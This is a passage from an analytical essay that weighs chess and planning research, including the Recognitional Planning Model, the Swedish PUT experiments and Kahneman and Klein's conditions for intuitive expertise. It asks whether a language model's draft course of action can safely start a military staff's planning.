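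Raab and colleagues conclude that take-the-first becomes reliable only at higher skill levels. Their strongest players resembled the weakest group from 2022, which they take as a sign that the rule extends across neighbouring skill levels. But that weakest group had shown no clear first-move advantage either, so the resemblance is not evidence for the rule.

Several other results fit the theory badly:

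- Stronger players again listed more options, when the researchers had predicted fewer. Players' ratings in the two fastest forms of online chess correlated with the number of moves they listed in all four positions, at between .23 and .44. Slower players may simply have run out of time to enter their ideas, as some complained afterwards. If so, the count partly measures speed, but it still gives no support to the idea that experts get by with fewer options.
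- The researchers expected players to stick with their first move more often in tactical positions. The players kept it in 28 percent of tactical cases and 47 percent of strategic ones.
- Moves improved with time. The average score was 2.32 for the 15-second moves and 2.93 for the moves players settled on without time pressure, and the chess program's evaluations improved too. The paper nevertheless says that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to square with these averages.

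A score of 2.32 is also low in absolute terms, closer to "inaccurate move that might cause problems" than to a move that holds the balance. Even the weaker claim that the first idea is good enough looks doubtful for these players, most of whom would beat any casual opponent. Only 7 percent of the fast answers were the optimal move, compared with 13 percent of the slow ones.

### Does more thought improve an expert's move?

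In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues gave a stronger group of chess players (average rating 2194) and a weaker group (average rating 1836) five minutes for each tactical position and asked them to think aloud. They then compared the first move each player mentioned with the move he finally chose. In both groups the final moves were better than the first ones, especially in hard positions.

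Overall, players chose the first move they had mentioned 45 percent of the time. In easy positions, stronger players kept it 73 percent of the time and weaker players 50 percent. In hard positions, stronger players kept it 22 percent of the time and weaker players 25 percent. Stronger players were therefore more likely than weaker ones to keep their first move in easy positions, but not in hard ones.

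Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object in *Intuition in chess* that players in such studies typically spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they mention any move, so the first move they say aloud is not a snap judgment. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of intuition, but it doesn't support stopping at the first option, because it means that players improved even on a first idea they had already had time to consider.

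The ten masters of 2022 suggest that the very best players might be different, and older evidence seemed to support this. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) reported that Garry Kasparov was only slightly weaker when he played half a dozen strong opponents at once, with little time for each move. His performance dropped from a rating of 2750 to 2646, which critics pointed out would have moved the best player in the world down to about 60th place. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall had reported in 1988 that masters kept up the quality of their moves in very fast games, but they studied only three masters and three weaker players. Their judge's ratings also failed to separate the two groups in slow games, which the masters should have won almost every time.

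Vidulich and Tsang used much stronger data, from 20 grandmasters who had played the same opponents in a normal tournament, at about three minutes a move, and in a blitz tournament, at about seven and a half seconds a move. A chess program measured, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss per move was 0.20 pawns in normal games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

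In 11 world championship matches among seven world champions, moves that the champions chose to make in under a minute usually lost less value than their slow moves, presumably because they had recognized that the position was easy. When the approaching deadline for the fortieth move forced them to play fast, their losses rose sharply. Part of a champion's skill, then, is knowing when the first idea is good enough. A staff officer who accepts the first draft because the theory says experts do so has not made that judgment.

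These results don't refute the RPD model as a whole. A grandmaster with three minutes may spend them imagining how one move would play out without comparing it with another, which Klein's model allows. Having less time would hurt such a player too, so we can't tell from the archive of games whether players tested one move or compared several. But Moxley and colleagues' players often ended up with a different move, so at least some of their gain came from replacing the first option.

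### Why practice puts the better options first

The usual explanation begins with memory. Chassy and colleagues describe a theory in which chess players store thousands of small patterns of pieces, called chunks, over years of play and study. When a chunk recurs often, it grows into a template, a larger pattern with slots that the player can fill in a fraction of a second. Players also store information with each pattern, such as typical moves, plans and threats. When a strong player recognizes a pattern on the board, the moves linked to it come to mind.

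That account also suggests why better moves would come to mind earlier. Suppose a player has met a certain pawn structure a hundred times. Pushing a pawn on the left worked in most of those games, a rook move worked in some, and a third idea usually lost. Each result strengthens or weakens the link between the structure and the move played, so next time the pawn push comes to mind first, and the player does not have to compare the three moves. A beginner who has met the structure twice also has links, but they reflect little more than chance, so there is no reason to expect his first idea to be better than his third.

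On this account, the order in which options come to mind depends on a person's own history, and it isn't equally reliable across everything that person does. Chess players who specialise in particular openings do much worse in positions from openings they don't play, by about a standard deviation of skill, roughly the gap between a grandmaster and a master. If a grandmaster's first idea is less reliable outside his own openings, a general's is likely to be less reliable in a kind of operation he has never run.

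Practice can also make the wrong option come to mind first. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* reports eye-tracking experiments in which experts and novices saw positions where a familiar winning pattern seemed available but a different move was best. Most players considered the familiar move first. They could usually reject it when it was a blunder, but eight experts and eight novices chose it when it was merely second-rate. Two of those experts still believed that it led to checkmate. A nearly good first option is therefore more dangerous than a plainly bad one, and a fluent plan from any source is more likely to be nearly good than absurd.

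The reason for stopping at the first option doesn't apply when someone else supplies it. Under the take-the-first heuristic, an expert stops because his next idea will probably be worse. If he starts from a machine draft, his next idea is the first one from his own memory, which may well be better than the draft, and he would miss it by stopping. Whether a model's own first answer is its best is a separate question that requires testing the model. The chess experiments support the view that the first option's advantage depends on who generated it more directly than the fireground interviews did, since they show the advantage only in people with a great deal of practice.

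Chess experiments also offer some support for the recognition reading. Chassy and colleagues showed 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, 56 positions for five seconds each and asked which side stood better and by how much. Differences in skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the players' errors. The positions came from other people's games, so strong players could assess situations they had no part in creating. But the players were judging positions, which is like assessing a battlefield, rather than moves that someone else had recommended. Their judgments were also worse when there were more pieces on the board.

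### What a board game cannot show about war

Chess offers close to ideal conditions for developing intuition. Both players see every piece, the rules never change, the result arrives within hours, and a serious player plays thousands of games. A brigade commander works from reports that may be old or wrong, against an enemy trying to mislead him, and may lead only a few large operations in his career. If even in chess the first-option advantage shows up clearly only in players rated above about 2400, there is little reason to assume that most commanders have it. Armies also have nothing like an Elo rating to identify the commanders who do.

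Judgments of chess moves differ even when strong programs are available to evaluate them. In the second of the four positions, the grandmasters gave five points to a bishop move that the program ranked below several others. No such program exists for comparing two plans to cross a river, and the plan the commander does not choose is never tried.

A course of action is also a larger undertaking than a chess move. A chess player can change direction on his next turn, but a course of action commits thousands of people for days, and much of its quality depends on timings and supply arrangements that no one has thought of when the idea first occurs. An experiment that gives a person 15 seconds to name a move can't show how good his first idea for a campaign would be once a staff had worked on it.

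Some of the bias instead favors deliberation. Chess rewards exact calculation because one missed reply can lose the game, so extra thinking time is especially valuable. In war, a long calculation based on a false report may be of little use, and delay does harm that a chess clock only roughly imitates. More thought might therefore help a commander less than it helped the chess players. Only trials with staffs can settle whether comparing plans is worth their time.

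## Trials of planning with a single course of action

Researchers in several armies have studied whether a headquarters that develops one plan does as well as one that compares several. Most used the Recognitional Planning Model (RPM), a procedure in which the commander sets one course of action early and the staff tests and details it. John Schmitt, a retired Marine captain, and Klein published it in 1999 in *A Recognitional Planning Model*. Their work drew on studies of Army, Navy and Marine headquarters going back to 1995. They reported that most staffs ignored the official planning steps during operations, and also during exercises unless someone was checking. New staff members still needed a procedure, so the two men wrote down what experienced planners seemed to do.

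### Who does what in the RPM

In the first stage the commander works out what the mission requires while thinking of a rough plan, whereas the MDMP puts the analysis first. Schmitt and Klein saw planners come to understand a mission by trying out a solution. The commander may do this alone or with a few trusted advisers, but five or six people is the limit. For the attack on a defended town, he might decide that a small force will hold the defenders in front while the main force crosses the river to the north. Subordinate units can start their own planning from this tentative decision.

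In the second stage the staff checks whether the idea can work and breaks it into tasks. The engineers count the bridging equipment, the supply officer calculates the fuel needed, and the planners give each battalion a mission, a route and a start time. In a large headquarters the commander may step out at this point. If the engineers find that they can build only one bridge, the staff returns the plan to him to amend or replace.

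The commander returns for the third stage, wargaming, along with the others who will carry out the plan. Under the MDMP, a staff usually wargames three friendly plans against the enemy's most likely action. Under the RPM, it wargames one friendly plan against several enemy actions, if time allows. If the plan holds up against them, it is good enough, and the staff does not compare it with other plans. In the fourth stage, the staff finishes the written order, most of which it should already have drafted, and the commander approves it.

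The staff may also think of a better plan while working on the first and take it to the commander, who may accept it, change it, reject it or have the staff develop it alongside the original. Schmitt and Klein thought this gave him a more meaningful choice than the MDMP usually does, because he would be comparing a satisfactory plan with one that might be better, rather than with two added only to make up the number.

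Critics objected that if a single plan failed late, the staff would have to start again with little time left. Schmitt and Klein answered that rejecting one plan and developing a second takes less time than developing and comparing several, and that first plans rarely fail completely. Arithmetic supports the first answer. If every plan takes a day to develop and test and has the same chance of failing, working through plans one at a time until one passes takes an average of 1.25 days when a fifth fail and two days when half fail. Developing three plans takes three days of work, so the RPM takes less work on average if fewer than two plans in three fail.

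That calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the plans, so it is a good argument for the procedure reading, but it assumes that the tests catch the plans that won't work.

### How often testing rejected a plan

Schmitt and Klein never saw a staff reject a plan because of a wargame. The wargame mainly helped people learn the plan, sort out coordination and rehearse. Schmitt and Klein thought a badly flawed plan was unlikely to get that far, because the staff's earlier analysis would have exposed it. But the wargames may instead have been poor at exposing fatal flaws, since a staff that has spent a day on its commander's plan has reasons not to reject it. Nobody deliberately included bad plans in these exercises, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

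For a commander's own plan this matters less, because most of the plans entering the process were workable. Suppose, for example, that testing catches half of all fatally flawed plans and never rejects a sound one. If 5 percent of commanders' first ideas are fatally flawed, about one in forty of the plans that pass will still be flawed. If 30 percent of drafts from some other source are fatally flawed, more than one in six of those that pass the same testing will be.

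The results of the exercises that Schmitt and Klein observed depended heavily on the quality of the first idea. A headquarters that uses a machine draft in the RPM's first stage still tests the draft, but it can no longer expect a good starting point because of the commander's experience.

### The commander as author

Schmitt and Klein wanted the commander to supply that starting point. They complained that under existing procedures, subordinates write the options and the commander picks one. They cited a 1996 study of a Marine regimental command post in which Klein, Schmitt and others found that the commander could produce better options than his staff "in a fraction of the time". One aim of the RPM was therefore to have commanders contribute ideas "rather than merely approving/disapproving" what others had prepared.

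Their paper doesn't report how many commanders the 1996 study covered or how the options were scored, so we can't judge how large the advantage was. The study gives the authorship reading limited support, but it only compares people with people. The commander beat his staff on both speed and quality. A language model would be faster than the commander, but we would have to test the model to know whether his options would be better.

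Schmitt and Klein had another reason for involving the commander, one that applies regardless of whose idea is better. They had seen planning sections hand finished plans to the officers who would run the operation, and much of the planners' understanding was lost in the handover. The officers often didn't use the documents because they had taken no part in the planning and couldn't follow the plans' logic. When a headquarters starts from a machine draft, a similar handover happens at the start, before anyone there has thought the problem through.

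They welcomed automation in the second stage, where much of the work is mechanical, and in the fourth, where software could turn the plan into documents as people think. But they judged that generating the course of action was not "a suitable candidate for planning support tools", because it needs a spark of creativity. They wrote that attempts to do it by analytical procedure generally gave sterile results.

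The Swedish officer and psychologist Peter Thunholm reached much the same conclusion at about the same time. In *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar*, a set of slides on decisions under time pressure, he went through the planning process and marked where computers could help. He suggested map displays for picturing the goal, templates of units and terrain, simulation tools, a bank of success factors to prompt ideas, and forms for orders. He suggested nothing for the steps where planners find a solution and develop it into a plan. He thought computers could easily support work that burdens working memory, but not creative work that is only partly conscious and depends on feeling.

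These judgments concerned software from around 2000. The complaint about sterile analytical methods may not apply to a language model, which does not plan by an explicit analytical procedure. The other part of the reasoning still applies, because the first idea was supposed to draw on the commander's own experience and grasp of the situation, and a draft that someone else's software wrote does not.

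### The Swedish model and its doubts about recognition

Thunholm built his own procedure, Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT), on the RPM, but he trusted recognition less than Schmitt and Klein did. In *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, which presents PUT, Thunholm (2000) pointed out that combat is rare, so even experienced officers seldom have expertise in leading it. He warned against exaggerating their ability to recognize a real combat situation and come up with a good option at once. In his slides, he also criticized the RPM for doing nothing to counter groupthink, not encouraging creativity, and treating the way people plan as the way they should plan.

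PUT therefore has more steps that open up the problem before anyone settles on a plan:

1. The commander leads the work of interpreting the mission and marks the result he wants on a map overlay. If there is time, a small separate group makes its own version without seeing his.
2. The staff assesses the situation, including what the enemy could do.
3. The commander and the planners sketch every solution that comes to mind in a few pencil strokes, without yet asking whether it is realistic. They aim for at least one and preferably several.
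4. They list the factors on which success will depend.
5. The commander usually picks one idea and leads the work of developing it into a full plan.
6. The staff simulates the plan against one or more enemy actions. Somebody who didn't help write it plays the enemy, and another staff member may have the job of criticizing it.
7. The commander decides, and the staff issues orders for the first phase only.

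Planning Under Time pressure (PUT) is single-option planning in the sense that the staff develops only one plan in detail. The commander may choose the third sketch or combine two, so PUT isn't a take-the-first method. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) also describes a shorter version, Quick PUT, which leaves out the sketching.

Thunholm gave three reasons why the commander, or the deputy who will lead the operation, should interpret the mission himself. This person is usually the most experienced tactician, and he would hardly want to leave the task to others in a real operation. Also, a planning group can't easily convey its thinking except face to face, so a commander who receives an interpretation over a data link will struggle to understand fully what the sender meant. For the fifth step, Thunholm also thought it important that the commander feel strongly about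 the plan, since he will probably need that conviction to inspire his subordinates and to persist when things go badly. Thunholm offered no experiment on this point, but if he is right, an excellent machine draft could make a weaker order than a slightly worse plan the commander believes in.

### What the Swedish experiments found

Thunholm ran two experiments comparing PUT with the Swedish Army's existing method, in which a staff officer develops three fairly detailed options and scores them against a set of criteria. Outside Thunholm's own papers, the fullest account in English of one of the experiments is in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Rolls, 2020), a master's thesis by a Canadian officer who argues that Canada should adopt recognition-based planning. In that experiment, students on the Swedish Army's staff officers' course planned a division's defence, half with PUT and half with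 the existing method, and a board of experts judged the quality of their decisions.

The trials of single-option planning measured different things, and most of them had no comparison group:

| Trial | Compared with | Speed | Plan quality | Participants' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Swedish experiments | The army's three-option method | Faster with one option | No difference in the first, higher with one option in the second | Rated PUT 5.1 for use in the field, the older method 2.7 |
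| Fort Leavenworth, 2003 | Participants' memory of the MDMP | At least 30 percent less time, by their own estimate | No score | Most preferred the RPM |
| Canadian battalions, 2016–17 | Nothing | No figure | No score | One member recalled that it worked well |

Thunholm concluded from the two experiments that PUT saved time without making plans worse. That is a reasonable reading, though the experiments may have been too small to detect a difference in quality. He and his American colleagues also described the single-option plans as somewhat bolder and better adapted to the situation than the others, which they said stuck too closely to doctrinal templates.

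PUT saved less time than people tend to assume. According to Rolls, officers using the older method took 17 percent longer to settle on a course of action, so PUT saved about 15 percent of their time. Another common summary, that PUT made planning tempo 20 percent faster, is close to the same figure. Users thought that PUT could save more than 25 percent of planning time. If developing two more options takes an officer only a sixth more time, comparing plans is more practical than its critics suggest.

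Participants' opinions are the weakest evidence of the three. Participants consistently liked PUT and were more confident in the decisions they made with it, but in the first experiment those decisions were not measurably better. A planner's comfort with a single plan is therefore poor evidence that the plan is good, wherever the plan came from.

### Were the officers really comparing?

The experiments have another weakness as a test of whether comparison helps, which is that many officers chose a plan early. Thunholm found that about 90 percent decided earlier than their method prescribed. His earlier slides give a figure of 15 to 50 percent for those who settled on a plan while still going through the basic facts. Rolls reports that once officers had committed to a plan, they distorted later information to favour it.

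Many of the officers in the three-option group had therefore probably made up their minds before they wrote their second and third options. The experiments show that asking for three plans gained little over asking for one, but they can't show that a staff would gain nothing from a genuine comparison.

Rolls also criticizes the older method because about 15 percent of the officers who used it rejected an option that scored higher than the one they chose. That is a fairly good record. If they had picked at random among three plans of clearly different quality, two thirds would have rejected a better one. But we can't tell whether they recognized the best plan or wrote one serious plan and two weak ones. The first explanation would support the recognition reading, though only indirectly, because that reading concerns other people's plans and these officers were judging their own.

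The planners in both groups thought up their own options, so the experiments don't show how well planners test a finished plan they are given. That test is the part of the procedure that matters most for a language model's draft.

### Fort Leavenworth

The US Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried the RPM for two weeks in 2003, with Klein and Thunholm taking part as researchers. The laboratory assembled a brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers from several Army laboratories, and trained them in the RPM for two days. Over the next five days, the staff planned and fought three versions of an attack in a scenario set around the Caspian Sea, then spent a day planning a stability and support operation. The researchers observed the staff, handed out questionnaires and interviewed key participants.

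The estimate of at least 30 percent less time came from the participants. No second staff worked the same problems with the MDMP, and no panel scored the plans. The participants often remarked that they were only doing what they always did. The designers took this as a success, because they had meant to describe existing practice. But it also means that the participants may have estimated the time saved by comparing the method with the MDMP as written, rather than with their usual practice.

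Some participants felt tempted, when using the RPM, to rush the analysis of the mission to reach a plan, and they wanted some of the MDMP's tools back. Others worried that a commander in battle might be too distracted to lead the planning. The staff therefore ran the next round with the deputy commander in charge, to show that he could lead it. The option then came from him, another experienced officer who belonged to the headquarters and knew the situation.

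Several participants recalled having to stick with poor plans that inexperienced staff members had started. Some of the discussion suggested that a commander would do better to spend 20 minutes at the start on the basic idea than ten hours later repairing a bad one. Participants never asked for a tool to generate or evaluate courses of action. They most often asked for help seeing the battlefield, such as an automated map of obstacles, and for a quick way to send out a hand-drawn sketch of the plan. These requests fit the finding from the fires that experienced people put most of their effort into understanding the situation. They are weaker evidence about language models, which none of the participants could have had in mind.

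### Trials in Britain, Australia and the field

British defence researchers ran at least two investigations of alternative planning procedures. The result Klein and his colleagues later cited was the face validity of the RPM, meaning that it looked right to the people who used it. This result concerns acceptance and does not show that the plans were better.

Kardos and Chapman (2003) came closer to measuring results in an Australian study, *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*. They gave two military and three civilian teams 20 minutes to plan before each battle in a computer wargame. The researchers filmed the planning, scored the teams' behaviour, and compared the scores with the ratio of enemy losses to the team's own losses. The teams' behaviour looked more like the RPM than like the Australian Army's step-by-step procedure. But the researchers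 found no strong link between how the teams planned and how well they did in battle.

Five teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and a loss ratio is a poor measure of whether a team achieved its mission. The civilians presumably had far less tactical experience than the soldiers, yet the participants' planning fit the RPM better than it fit doctrine. People may therefore plan in a way that resembles the RPM when they are short of time, whether or not they have the expertise that would make it work. To an observer, a staff that hurriedly adopted a machine's first plan would look much like an expert staff.

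Units have also used the method in training. An American artillery battalion at Fort Drum, New York, adopted it soon after the unit formed in 2004 and used it during a rotation at one of the Army's main training centres. Its leaders recommended it to other battalions. In Canada, the 2nd Battalion of the Royal Canadian Regiment used a version from another infantry battalion while preparing for high readiness in 2016 and 2017. Rolls, who served in the unit, recalls that people saw the process as an effective way to use the commanding officer's experience. A sister battalion used a British planning method in the same period, but Rolls doesn't report a comparison of the two. These accounts show that units can plan this way under demanding conditions, but they come from people who favoured the method.

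### The premortem and the commander's interview

The Leavenworth trial added two checks to the RPM because its designers knew that a commander's intuition can be wrong. The first is the premortem. The planners assume that the plan has failed, and each of them separately writes down why. The group then uses the answers to repair the plan, or drops it if somebody has found a fatal flaw. Working separately brings out the doubts of quieter members and makes groupthink less likely. Because everyone has been told to explain the failure, a junior officer can name a weakness without contradicting his commander.

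The premortem was optional at Leavenworth, but the staff insisted on it in every round and moved it earlier and earlier in the process. Most participants found it useful. Nobody reported how many serious flaws it exposed or whether the plans improved.

The premortem works for any plan, including one drafted by a language model. It may even be easier with a model's draft, because no senior officer's pride is at stake. But the staff still have to supply the reasons for failure, and they will miss a flaw that none of them has the experience to imagine. Staff who adopt a draft because they can't think of a plan themselves are likely to miss such flaws.

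The second check is the commander's interview, in which the commander explains why he chose the plan and what he wants it to achieve, and his staff and subordinate commanders question him. The questions expose misunderstandings and weak assumptions. If a language model drafted the plan, the commander can explain what he likes about it but not the reasoning that produced it, and the model's own explanation may be unreliable.

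The interview could still test whether a commander should adopt a machine draft. If he can defend the draft under questioning without just repeating its reasons, say what he expects to happen at each stage, and explain what would make him change it, he has done much of the thinking he would have done to write it himself.

Rolls proposes adding the sketching step from PUT as a third check, partly because experience can make a commander predictable. First ideas often come from training and doctrine that the enemy has also studied. A draft from a widely available language model might be even easier to predict, since an enemy can describe the same situation to the same model.

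### When the commander has no first idea

The RPM doesn't always require the commander to write the plan. The manual for the Leavenworth trial lets him ask his staff for input. If the situation is too unfamiliar for him to recognize what to do, the staff can analyze the mission thoroughly and suggest a course of action. Schmitt and Klein also describe four officers in an Army division's planning cell who produced a revised order in 35 minutes. The officers saw at once how the existing plan had to change and corrected it further as they wrote. Since the staff may supply the first idea, it is fair to ask why a language model shouldn't be allowed to do the same.

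The strongest point in the language model's favour is that everyone finds it harder to recognise what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Klein, Thunholm and their colleagues conceded that a commander without experience of a mission will produce a worse plan with the RPM, but argued that the same is true of a staff using the MDMP. A language model that has learned from accounts of many kinds of operation might then suggest something that nobody in the headquarters would have thought of. Tests of its drafts would be needed to show whether its suggestions are good enough.

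A staff, however, proposes a plan after analysing the mission and can answer questions about what it noticed and left out. Its members then spend hours testing the plan and remember what they learn. The four officers at the division already knew the plan they were changing. A model has only the information about the mission that somebody has typed in or connected to it. If the model writes the plan before the staff has analysed the mission, the staff also loses its main task under the manual in this situation.

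A harder problem is that the exception applies when the commander can't recognize the situation, which is also when he is least able to judge a plan for it. If he turns to a machine draft only in such cases, he will rely on it when his own check on it is weakest and when, on the recognition reading, he has the least justification for adopting it.

A language model's draft fits better later in the RPM, when the commander has formed his own idea and the staff may bring him an alternative. The language model could supply that alternative, or add a few sketches in PUT's third step after the commander and planners have drawn their own. The commander would then read the draft with his own view of the situation already formed. The draft would also be adopted only if it were better than a plan the staff had been improving for hours. If the draft came first, there would be no such plan to compare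 it with.

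## When a first answer deserves trust: the theoretical conditions

The planning trials did not show whose first idea a staff can safely build on. Klein had worked on a broader version of that question with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgment. They expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

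Both conditions follow from their view that intuition is recognition, the same process that brings a familiar move to a chess player's mind. If no cue predicts what will happen, the learner has nothing useful to store. If good cues exist but he never finds out how his guesses turned out, he can't tell which cues to keep.

Kahneman and Klein call an environment "high-validity" when its cues have stable relationships to later events or to the results of actions. A burning building very likely gives early signs that it will collapse, so a fire officer can learn them. A share price probably gives no early signs of how it will move, because traders would already have acted on them. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where a player can make the best bet and lose.

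People can also learn the wrong lesson from their environment. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, and each case confirmed his intuition.

### What a commander has had the chance to learn

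Kahneman and Klein list warfare, like poker, as an environment that is both highly valid and uncertain. They offer no evidence for this, and it is probably truer of some parts of war than of others. The time a column needs to cross a bridge is fairly predictable, but whether an enemy brigade will withdraw after losing its forward positions is much less so. Predicting the political effect of a campaign resembles the long-term forecasting in a large study they cite, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

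Kahneman and Klein also argue that professionals usually have expertise in only some of their tasks, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. A commander choosing a course of action has to judge the ground, the timing and the enemy's intentions, and may be excellent at the first two but poor at the third. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite lists intelligence analysts, who supply much of the judgment about enemy intentions, among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly.

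Feedback is the harder condition for a commander to meet. The ShadowBox Training primer recounts an argument between the economists Ken Binmore and Richard Thaler. Binmore held that intuition becomes more rational as people learn from their mistakes. Thaler replied that this worked for buying milk, but that nobody gets enough feedback on marriage or retirement. The primer counts the military among the fields where feedback can be sufficient, which is believable for a platoon leader who has run dozens of practice ambushes. A brigade commander gets less feedback because he plans few attacks, and when one succeeds he can't easily tell whether the plan was good or the enemy weak.

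Exercises give officers more practice, but they can create a mild version of the typhoid problem. If the opposing force always fights by the manual, officers get prompt, clear feedback on fighting an enemy they may never meet.

The timing of feedback matters too. *Professional Judgments and "Naturalistic Decision Making"*, a 2006 chapter by Ross, Shafer and Klein, repeats a list of features that define the settings studied in the research tradition Klein founded. One is that people act, see the result and act again, rather than making a single decision. A fire officer learns within minutes whether the hoses are working, but a commander who approves a plan two days before an attack must commit much more before he sees any result.

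A commander's confidence can't make up for these gaps. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality, and that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition came from skill. But they also found that experts can notice when a situation breaks a familiar pattern, so a commander's feeling that something is odd deserves more weight than his feeling that he is right.

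### Applying the conditions to a language model

The two conditions do not require the learner to be human. In *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, Waters and Gobet describe the necessary regularities as learnable "whether by humans or algorithms". The difficulty lies in what a language model has had the chance to learn.

During training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, and software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model to make that word more likely. This happens an enormous number of times, with immediate and unambiguous feedback. As practice in predicting text, it meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than almost any human occupation. Such a model should be very good at reproducing the usual form of a plan, with a main effort, a reserve and a supply annex in the usual places. But a plan that led to victory and one that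 led to defeat can be equally typical as writing, and training rewards the model for predicting either.

The text around a plan often reveals how the plan turned out. A history of a failed river crossing usually explains the failure, and a model that predicts such explanations well has learned something about crossings. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions software can check. Software can't check a plan to take a defended town in the same way. A developer could use a combat simulation, but the model would then learn what wins in the simulation, which may not win in combat.

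Another difficulty is that the model has only the cues it is given. A typed description would probably have left out the heat and quiet that alarmed the captain in the burning house, because nobody yet knew they mattered. The planner who describes a mission chooses what to include, so the model's draft depends partly on his judgment of what is important. Connecting the model to maps, drone images and unit reports would reduce this difficulty. A brigade commander also sees most of the battle through reports, so in this respect the model differs less from him than from a fire captain.

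Whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy seems to depend on the task. *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes a study in which people and chatbots predicted events such as football games and said how sure they were. The chatbots' confidence was as accurate as people's, and sometimes more so. They also played Pictionary, a game of guessing what a drawing shows, and judged their own performance before and after. People's judgments were more accurate after playing, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's were less accurate.

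Cash and Oppenheimer attribute this to the feeling of difficulty. People who struggled with a drawing remember struggling, and Cash and Oppenheimer doubt that chatbots have anything equivalent. If they are right, a model might estimate reasonably well how often river crossings fail, yet give no useful warning that a particular plan is poor. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and the chatbots are two years old, so the result is a reason to test current models on planning but doesn't show how they would perform.

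### The case for the machine

An officer might study a few hundred battles closely in a career. A model's training text probably includes a large share of the military history, doctrine and after-action reports published on the open internet, some of it about kinds of operation that nobody in a given headquarters has seen. Few commanders meet the practice condition for every mission they might receive, so the choice is often between a model with second-hand knowledge and an officer with little knowledge of any kind.

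A system that learns from experts can also outdo them. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they weighed the evidence the same way every time. But a language model doesn't clearly share that advantage, because its drafts vary from one request to the next.

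A review of 136 studies comparing clinical judgment with mechanical prediction provides more general support. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein accept this evidence but say that such methods need a measurable outcome and a set of similar cases. Personal loans meet both conditions, but brigade attacks don't, because there are few comparable cases and no agreed way to score the outcome.

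*Latent Expertise*, from the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, makes the most direct claim that language models have expertise. It cites studies in which they diagnosed diseases better than doctors, although nobody had designed them for that. It also applies the recognition reading to machine output, arguing that human experts should bring out this expertise because they can easily judge whether work in their own field is good.

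There is some psychological support for the idea that people can recognize solutions they couldn't find themselves. Kahneman and Klein note that a few great chess players saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find unaided but could recognize as sound when led through them. They also mention a word puzzle that asks what links *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people quickly find *sky*, yet everyone accepts it once they hear it. If plans are like this, a commander could recognize a better plan than he could have written.

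A person might even check a language model's draft more carefully than his own first idea. Kahneman and Klein cite a puzzle in which a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball. Between half and nine tenths of students at American universities gave that answer, though adding up the prices shows that it is wrong. People often fail to check an idea that simply came to them, but a machine's draft doesn't give them that feeling of having seen the answer.

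The word puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem, however, are easy to check by trying *skydive* and *skylight* or adding two prices. A plan to cross a river has no such test, so the commander has to judge it with the same knowledge he would have needed to write it.

### The case against

Written cases leave out much of what experts know. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but when researchers questioned them about particular incidents, they identified cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

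A model trained on the medical writing of the time would have missed the unpublished cues and might have applied the adult signs to infants. Once the researchers had put the nurses' knowledge into a training guide, a model could have learned it there. The objection is therefore strongest in fields where nobody has written down what the experts know. Armies write down a great deal, but after-action reports mostly record what units did and seldom what made a commander uneasy. They also can't record how the plans he rejected would have turned out.

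Cash and Oppenheimer argue more broadly that human experts build complicated knowledge on simple foundations, so a pianist who can play a sonata can also play a chord. They say chatbots learn associations without always having the foundations, and so can solve university mathematics problems but fail at addition. They also expected a chatbot to struggle if the rules of chess changed to let the king move two squares, while a strong player would adapt. These examples no longer describe well what models can do, and Cash and Oppenheimer themselves expected chatbots to overcome particular tests.

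Their examples are out of date, but the unevenness they describe persists. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, still describe such systems as superhuman on some tasks and brittle on others. This is close to fractionated expertise, but a model's limits are harder to judge than a person's. A commander has some idea of where a fellow officer's experience runs out because he knows the officer's career. A model has no career to judge by, and its developers generally keep the training text secret.

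Unusual situations are a particular worry because a model may answer the familiar version of the problem instead. A Modern War Institute article cites a study in which models given an altered version of a well-known logic puzzle tended to give the standard answer even when it no longer fitted. Chess experts make a similar mistake when a familiar winning pattern hides a better move. Such errors are dangerous in any military planner, human or model, because a deceptive enemy tries to make an unusual situation look usual. A headquarters therefore needs to know how often its model makes this mistake.

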